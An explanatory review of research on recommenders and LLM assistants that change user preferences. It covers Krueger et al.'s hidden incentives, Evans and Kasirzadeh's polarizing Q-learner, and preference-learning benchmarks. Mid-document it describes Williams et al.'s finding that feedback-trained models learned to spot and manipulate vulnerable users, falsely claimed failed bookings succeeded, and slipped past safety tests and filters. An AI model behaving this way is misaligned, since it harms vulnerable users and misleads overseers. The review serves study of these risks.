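When a company can't randomize, it can compare similar readers who received different policies for reasons unrelated to their tastes. For instance, it may have introduced a new recommender in one region before another, or a technical fault may have switched off personalization for a day. These comparisons work for the same reason as the hurricanes, and they fail if the reason for the difference also affects preferences. For example, a region that gets the new recommender during its own election campaign is a poor comparison for one that doesn't, because the campaign may itself change readers' preferences.

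### Why personalized logs mislead

Ordinary logs lack this kind of variation because the assistant chooses items based on what readers did before. Suppose preferences never change and the assistant first shows every reader a calm item. It then shows outrage to the readers who ignored that item and another calm item to the rest. Of the readers who get outrage, 69% prefer it, compared with 3% of the others. An analyst who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that outrage items have a large effect on preferences.

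The analyst could limit the comparison to readers with the same history, but a personalizing assistant may show all of them the same thing. If everyone who ignored a calm item gets outrage next, the data include no one with that history who got something else, which is an extreme case of the coverage problem.

The logs of an assistant that assumes fixed types lack some of the most informative records. Such an assistant would not show a second outrage item to a new reader who had ignored the first, so its logs can't contain the three-item example. But they can contain conversions from calm to outrage. Suppose a reader ignores a calm item, then an outrage item, then another calm item, and finally clicks on two outrage items. A personalizing assistant would choose exactly these items. The probability that the reader always preferred outrage is 99.5% if types are fixed, but 33% if outrage items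 convert half of the calm readers who see them.

A little randomness would help tell different readers from changing ones. If the assistant picks items at random for 1% of readers, or occasionally for everyone, and records the probability of each choice, analysts can compare readers who had the same history and then saw different items.

Researchers outside the company have even less data to work with. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for people to change their preferences, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit that is meant to capture this difficulty. Studying a commercial system avoids the artificial setting of most academic work, but the available data are only a biased fraction of what the recommender uses. Without the rest of the data, and without a group of similar readers who used a different recommender,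 a trend could come from the recommender, from the people who remain in the sample, or from changes in the book market.

### Asking people directly

Even a randomized experiment measures clicks, which depend on attention and layout as well as preferences. A company could instead ask people what they want before and after they use the system, in a setting that the recommender doesn't control. But people's answers change even without a recommender, and the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives an idea of how much.

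Participants answered 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, with no more than three days between sessions. The order of the patients and their characteristics varied at random, so people could not easily remember earlier answers. Answers to repeated comparisons changed 6% to 20% of the time, but this doesn't by itself show that preferences changed. A person with constant preferences who picks the less preferred patient one time in ten would also change answers at a rate in that range.

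The researchers therefore also looked at how people made their decisions. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicted choices from eight patient characteristics, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. A person's models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. If people's preferences and the amount of randomness in their answers were constant, the time between sessions should make no difference. The correlation was weak, at $-0.12$, but two weeks is a short time to look for moral change.

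The researchers then grouped the 404 participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were stable in both respects and the 153 who were unstable in both. AI models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, though this model made more errors for every group. For the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to make more errors as time passed, and the increase was clear in three of four tests.

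That decline could mean that people's values moved away from the ones the model had learned, or that people answered more carelessly as the study went on. Similarly, many of the participants with stable answers relied on fewer characteristics of the patients over time. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. An AI system should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one caused by reflection, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

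Researchers studying a recommender should ask a control group the same questions they ask its users. Without a control group, they can't attribute a before-and-after difference among the users to the recommender. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions, so researchers running a long study also need to check whether the people who stay are typical.

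### Better understanding or more influence

A recommender that gets more clicks may have learned what people like, or it may have led them to click on things they didn't originally like. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, try to separate these cases by measuring simulated users' preferences before the recommender acts. Each user first rates every item on its own, and the highest-rated items are that user's initial favorites. A recommender then interacts with the users, and the researchers track how many items the users click on, what share of those clicks goes to initial favorites, and how much the users' ranking of favorites shifts.

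In two of the four experiments, models trained on records of real behavior simulated the users. One of these experiments used logs from games made by NetEase. The table compares a recommender that always ranks items by users' initial preferences, a reinforcement learning (RL) system trained to maximize clicks, and two versions of BERT4Rec, which predicts clicks from a user's history. One version uses only the history from before the experiment, and the other also uses new clicks. Both versions learned from data the RL system had collected. A shift of 0 means users' favorites are unchanged, and 1 means they are completely different.

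| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favorites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial preferences | 43.8% | Nearly 100% | 0.650 |
| BERT4Rec, earlier history only | 45.7% | 69.5% | 0.756 |
| BERT4Rec, with new clicks | 49.5% | 61.1% | 0.769 |
| RL, maximizes clicks | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.774 |

Higher click totals came with a smaller share of clicks on the initial favorites, so the extra clicks did not come from serving those favorites better. In most of the experiments, recommenders trained on more of a click-maximizing system's data also got more clicks but a smaller share on favorites. A company that trains each new recommender on the previous one's logs could therefore unintentionally pass on the earlier recommender's influence.

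The cause could also be something other than preference change. In the other experiment based on real records, which used search sessions, the recommender only arranged five results on a single page. Compared with arranging them by initial preference, arranging them to maximize clicks raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2% and lowered the favorites' share from 84% to 55%. This is partly because an item looks better next to a worse one. Such an arrangement exploits how people compare things, but it need not change what they want afterwards.

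The preference shifts are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues measure a shift from the user's starting point and count it as manipulation if it raises the platform's revenue, whatever the intent. But even the recommender that ranked by initial preferences produced a shift of 0.650, so most of the 0.774 shift under the RL system is not specific to maximizing clicks. Those two shifts differ by about 0.12, and the shifts under the two versions of BERT4Rec differ by 0.013.

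Some of the shift may not reflect any change in people. The simulated user is a model that predicts the next click from past clicks, and past clicks can be informative because people differ from one another. Suppose someone trains such a model on news readers whose preferences never change. For a new reader, it correctly predicts a 26% chance of a click on an outrage item. After one such click, it correctly predicts 65%, because this reader is now more likely to be one of those who always preferred outrage. Anyone who uses the model as a simulated reader would see a large shift in preference, although no real reader has changed. This error, treating information about a reader as a change in the reader, is the reverse of the fixed-type assistant's, which was to treat a change it had caused in the user as information about a fixed type.

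The researchers' experiments show that recommenders can raise clicks by exploiting patterns in models of real users' records. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that recommenders can manipulate real users. The same uncertainty would apply to the preference model that Carroll and colleagues trained in 2022 if it were used with real logs. Finding out whether a simulated shift would happen in real people requires an experiment that varies what they see.

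## Training on fixed-type assumptions when real users change

When real users can change, the effect of a fixed-type assumption depends on whether the system plans with a model or learns from results. A system that plans inside a fixed-type model has no incentive to change the user's type, but it can do so by mistake. A system that learns from its results with real users can learn that changing them increases its reward, even if its designers assumed that types were fixed. A system trained on simulated users can learn only the kinds of influence that the simulation allows.

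### Influence by accident

Suppose the original news assistant has the same audience and click rates as before and plans as if readers' types never changed, but each outrage item turns a calm reader into an outrage reader with probability 0.5. The assistant shows a calm item first, then shows outrage whenever the reader is more likely to be the outrage type. One ignored calm item is enough to make "outrage" the likelier type, and one in ten calm readers ignores the first item by chance. These readers are then shown an outrage item, which converts half of them.

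Over ten items, the assistant converts about 6.3% of calm readers in this way, raising the share of readers who prefer outrage from 20% to 25%. The conversions are a side effect of ordinary errors about readers' preferences.

Such side effects can build up. Suppose the same readers come back every evening. Before each session, the designer measures how many prefer outrage and gives the assistant the correct figure, but the assistant keeps no record of individual readers. While the figure is below one half, the assistant behaves as it did on the first evening and converts another 6.3% of the remaining calm readers. After eight evenings, 52.5% of readers prefer outrage. On the ninth, the assistant opens with an outrage item because that is now the better guess, and by the end of the session about 80% prefer outrage. The designer treated these correct figures as facts about the audience, although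 the assistant had partly produced them.

A recommender can also change its audience without changing any individual reader. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. In a recommender, this includes changes in what a given user wants and in which users stay. Suppose the assistant shows everyone an outrage item, and readers return the next day only if they clicked. The assistant loses 74% of its readers, but the click rate on outrage items rises from 26% to 65% because outrage readers now make up 69% of the audience. A standard fixed-type model misses this effect because it draws the type for each new episode from the same distribution, whatever happened in earlier episodes.

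### How training can reveal an incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. An incentive to convert readers can therefore be present in the real setting even when the designer's fixed-type model contains none. Whether it stays hidden depends on the details of training.

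They built two very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Suppose the first number otherwise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the second has variance 1. The expected squared errors then add up to

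$$1+\sigma^2 \quad\text{for predicting 0 and 0,}\qquad 1.25 \quad\text{for predicting 0 and just over 0.5.}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, the second policy has the lower long-run loss. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't reach it, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the loss at the current step, which always pulls the second prediction back toward 0.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction has risen above 0.5 tends to have a lower loss when the learners are compared, so the procedure tends to copy it. With this outer loop, learners often failed the test, although their loss function had not changed. Each learner's own updates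 treat every step as a separate problem, but the outer loop compares results that carry over from one step to the next.

Companies run a similar outer loop when they compare two versions of a product on real users and keep the one that performs better. In the ten-item example with no click noise, a match earns 1 point from a calm reader and 3 from an outrage reader. Two versions of the assistant both assume fixed types and, after the first item, show whichever kind the reader's latest response indicates they prefer. Version A correctly assumes that 20% of readers prefer outrage, so it opens with a calm item. Version B assumes 30%, so it opens with an outrage item. If types really were fixed, version A would earn 13.4 points and version B 13.2. But if outrage items convert half of the calm readers who see them, version B's opening item converts 40% of the whole audience, raising its score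 to 19.2, while version A still earns 13.4. The company keeps the version with the wrong estimate because it changes more readers. Neither version plans to influence anyone, and the people who run the comparison may not know that either version changes readers' preferences.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so if a learner gives up some reward to change its environment, another learner gets the benefit. This worked in both of their simple tests. A company could do something similar by switching readers between versions every evening, so that both versions would share the later benefit of converting a reader. Influence that increases reward within the same evening would still be rewarded. The method also requires that the copies don't affect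 one another, which may not hold if readers of one version talk to readers of the other.

The second test shows that a learner designed to be short-sighted may not behave that way. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Suppose, for illustration, that after cooperating it earns 2 points for cooperating again and 3 for defecting, while after defecting it earns 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting again. Defecting always earns one point more in the current round, but constant cooperation earns 2 points per round and constant defection only 1. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect, but Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes learned to cooperate. This can happen if the agent doesn't keep track of its last move and tends to repeat it. It then cooperates mostly after cooperating and defects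 mostly after defecting, so cooperation appears to earn more. A recommender that shows outrage for weeks at a time could misjudge outrage items in the same way, by crediting today's item with clicks that last week's items made possible.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. It also changed the user base more, even at the same level of performance. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. The researchers built the influence into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase influence, but it doesn't measure how much influence real recommenders have.

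Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. In 2016, YouTube predicted how long the user would keep watching during the session for each candidate video, and chose the video with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects data and retrains the predictor, it is performing policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges to the policy that is best for the whole session, even though picking the highest prediction each time looks short-sighted.

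The ten-item example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the assistant starts with the plan that is best for fixed types, but shows a few items at random so that its logs include every choice. Consider a reader who has just clicked on the opening calm item, with nine items left. Under the existing plan, showing another calm item leads to 9 points over the rest of the session. Showing an outrage item leads to 14.5 on average, because half of these readers stay calm and give 8 points from the remaining items, while the other half ignore one more calm item and then give 21. A predictor trained on these logs therefore ranks the outrage item first after one round of retraining, even if it wasn't designed to model changing preferences. In practice, as Carroll and colleagues note, the predictions may be poor, the world keeps changing, and companies often filter and rearrange the results,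 so how closely real systems follow this pattern is an open question.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a system that learned by trial and error from the beginning, using Q-learning to maximize engagement over time. They simulated political news readers whose views could become more polarized depending on what they saw. The system consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations and then to serve the polarized tastes it had created. It learned this from the users' responses, so the designers did not have to give it a theory of preference change.

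In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found similar behavior in language models. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-style conversations and a booking service. Some of the trained models earned good ratings by encouraging harmful habits such as drug use, and others by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The false booking claim changes what the user believes, but neither behavior needs to change what the user wants.

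When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models still learned to recognize and manipulate them, while behaving well with everyone else. The arithmetic explains why recognition matters so much. Suppose manipulation gains $g$ points of approval from a vulnerable user and loses $l$ points from anyone else. A model that treats everyone alike gains from it only if

$$0.02\,g>0.98\,l,$$

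that is, if $g$ is more than 49 times $l$. A model that can tell the two groups apart gains whenever $g$ is positive. Vulnerability can be a fixed trait, so the same inference that lets an assistant adapt to each user can also show it whom to manipulate.

Such behavior is easy to overlook. If one conversation in 50 involves a vulnerable user, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad conversations during training, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

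All of these experiments used simulated users whose behavior could reward a system for influencing them. They show that a system can learn to get such rewards through training, but not how often real people give them.

### What a simulated user can teach

Developers now train many assistants on simulated conversations because real ones are slow and expensive to collect. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the transition function of the assistant's world, since the user's reactions determine what the assistant encounters next. An assistant trained on a simulator therefore learns to deal with the simulator's reactions, and what it learns may not carry over to real people.

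To measure the difference, the researchers trained copies of the same assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else constant. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user with a certain goal. Another started from real people's opening messages, and a third added a persona, such as an impatient user. For the last, they fine-tuned the language model on messages real people had written to chatbots. They then tested the assistants on 1,024 real conversations kept out of training, with other language models as judges.

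| Simulated user in training | Wins against the initial assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Language model playing a user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Language model with a persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

In a further test with 283 people, the assistant trained on the simplest simulator won 51% of comparisons with the initial assistant, no better than chance. The one trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. A larger language model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but did not do the same for the role-playing simulators. So training can make an assistant perform better with simulated users without making it perform better with real people.

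These results measure the quality of the conversations, which lasted at most five rounds in training. They don't show whether either assistant changed what people wanted. The way the researchers assigned goals would also tend to hide such a change. A language model read each recorded conversation and summarized the user's overall goal, which the simulator then kept from start to finish. If the original chatbot had talked someone into a different goal halfway through, the summary could present the new goal as the one the person had all along.

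### Tests with assigned preferences

Several recent methods and benchmarks give each simulated user a preference or goal and measure how well an assistant finds and serves it. Their formal models have fixed types. For example, *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP in which the hidden part is the user's goal. The transition function generates the user's next message but has no rule for changing the goal. In one of the paper's tasks, the simulated user wants a particular document, and the assistant's score depends on how closely its draft resembles that document.

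*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies when an assistant should ask a question before acting. The model draws the user's intent $\theta$ once. The assistant simulates how the user would answer under each of several possible intents. It then estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On a benchmark of household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often chose to act first.

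This is good evidence that the method efficiently learns what it needs to know. But the calculation scores a question only by how much the answer reveals about $\theta$. If people partly form a preference when someone asks about it, as the research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests, the question helps produce the answer, and the calculation counts that effect as information.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 preference settings for how an assistant should behave while it works, such as whether to ask for confirmation before each step. Each simulated user gets one setting, with instructions to express it through the conversation without ever stating it. Language models then judge how well the assistant adapted. On average, four assistants scored 7.6% higher on user experience and 18.5% higher on matching the assigned preference when they had access to preference information.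 The judges' scores correlated moderately to strongly with human ratings (0.52 to 0.78).

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) explicitly assumes that a user's preferences stay stable while its system, CLIPR, is in use. CLIPR asks the user a few questions and writes down rules such as "always serve drinks cold". Its procedure for revising these rules is meant to correct misunderstandings, not to follow changes in taste. On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, each time at least matching the best of eight alternatives. In a study with 30 people, it also did better than the comparison methods, and participants found it less effort than giving feedback continually.

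CLIPR can be slow to adapt when the fixed-type assumption fails and a user's preferences change. It accepts a new rule only if that rule would have been at least as accurate as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision. Suppose a user has chosen cold drinks 30 times under the current rules and then comes to prefer hot ones. The new rule "serve drinks hot" is wrong about all 30 earlier choices, so CLIPR can't adopt it until the user has asked for hot drinks 30 times, unless it finds a rule that separates the old requests from the new ones. The check is still sensible, because it protects good rules from one misleading answer. If being served cold drinks gradually makes the user like them, the system's accuracy rises and it has less reason to ask questions.

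Tests of this kind can show whether an assistant picks up on hints, how many questions it needs, and which of two methods serves a known preference better. They can't measure whether the assistant changes the user's preferences, because they score it against an assigned preference that stays fixed. Suppose an assistant persuades a *PrefIx* user who wanted frequent confirmations to prefer none, and then stops asking for them. The judges compare its behavior with the original setting, so they mark it down for failing to adapt, just as they would an assistant that never understood what the user wanted.

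Scoring against the assigned preference is a form of initial reward, so it does not directly reward the assistant for making users easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues instead trained on the simulated users' own ratings, which the assistant could affect during the conversation. A good score against assigned preferences is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant will behave after a company trains it on real users' approval.

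### Simulated users who give in

A simulated user may not keep to the preference in its instructions. In the formal model, the type $\theta$ is constant, but the language model that plays the user produces each message from the whole conversation so far,

$$x_{k+1}\sim P(x\mid \theta,h_k,y_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the earlier conversation and $y_k$ is the assistant's latest message. Nothing in this formula makes $\theta$ outweigh a persistent argument. If the assistant keeps insisting that confirmations are a waste of time, a simulated user with instructions to want them may start to agree. The label is still the same, but the user now behaves as if it had changed.

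Suh and colleagues note that language models playing users tend to be unrealistically cooperative and predictable. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained on cooperative simulators could learn to pressure users, especially if the simulated user also supplies the reward. The teacher trained on simulated students, for example, steered their stated preferences. With real people, the same pressure might fail, or it might work on a few. A simulator that always sticks to its label would give the assistant no experience of persuading anyone, so good behavior in that simulation would not show how the assistant behaves with people it can persuade.

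A developer can test for this by running the same simulated user twice, once with the assistant under study and once with a neutral script, and asking the same question about preferences at the end of each run. The developer needs to repeat the comparison many times because the simulator's responses vary randomly. A consistent difference would show that the assistant changes the simulated user's answers, but not whether people respond in the same way.

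### Cutting the path through preferences

A designer who knows that users can change might deliberately train a system as if the system could not change them, using the path-specific objective described earlier. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. There may be no acceptable way to rank political beliefs, or designers might not trust themselves to describe one, so the objective does not rank them.

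Let $Z$ be the delicate state (here, the reader's preference), $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent chooses $a$ to maximize the expected value of

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the total reward from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, calculated as if the preference had developed as it would have after the default action. If a reader would have stayed calm after the default action, an outrage item yields no reward from that reader later, because the calculation assumes the reader is still calm. When preferences would stay constant by default, the agent therefore evaluates its plans as a fixed-type planner does, except that it can respond to a reader who has changed.

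The method leaves influence out of the objective, but to do this it needs a causal model of how actions affect preferences. To evaluate a series of outrage items, the agent has to know how a reader would respond to them if seeing them had no effect on the reader's taste. No real reader is ever in that position, and experiments alone generally can't supply this information except for effects one step ahead.

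Because side effects remain possible, the approach is safe only if $Z$ is also *stable*, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that falls apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people encounter many influences and can think critically about them, but it offers no way to prove stability.

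Besides doubting that side effects are harmless, Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving preference change out of the model doesn't solve the problem. They compare it to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that an algorithm can't discriminate by race if it isn't given data on race. In practice, other information, such as an address, can stand in for race. Similarly, a recommender without a variable for changing preferences still has data on the user's clicks, and its earlier recommendations affect those clicks.

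The accidental conversions of calm readers support this objection. Cutting the path would not prevent most of them, because the assistant converts these readers while trying to serve what it believes they already want. But a designer who models conversion can find a remedy that loses few clicks. The assistant could show outrage only once the responses that point to outrage outnumber those that point to calm by at least two, instead of by one. This reduces the conversions over ten items from 6.3% of calm readers to 0.7%. Under the fixed-type model, the estimated loss is about 0.11 clicks out of 8.7. The change has no benefit in that model, so a designer who relied on it alone would have no reason to make the change.

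Carroll and colleagues' argument about preventing harm also applies to detecting it. A monitoring system that assumes fixed types would wrongly classify readers whose preferences had been changed as readers whose preferences were well understood.

The case for removing the incentive is still strong. A system with an incentive to influence people will use whatever ability it has to find ways to do so, rather than influencing them only by accident. In the ten-item example, where responses contain no noise, the assistant that maximizes real-time reward converts almost everyone, while one with a path-specific objective converts nobody. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding the system for keeping preferences as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

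The system also gets no reward for beneficial influence, such as getting a student interested in mathematics. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of every objective that relies on how people would have developed without the system.

A designer can combine the two positions by using different models for different purposes. The assistant can estimate a reader's current preference with a model in which the items it showed may have changed that preference, and evaluate its plans with an objective that gives no credit for such changes. The designer can then run experiments to check for side effects and add safeguards where they occur. The same restriction has to apply to decisions made outside the assistant. If the company compares several versions, each with a path-specific objective, and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may still select a version whose side effects make readers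 click more.
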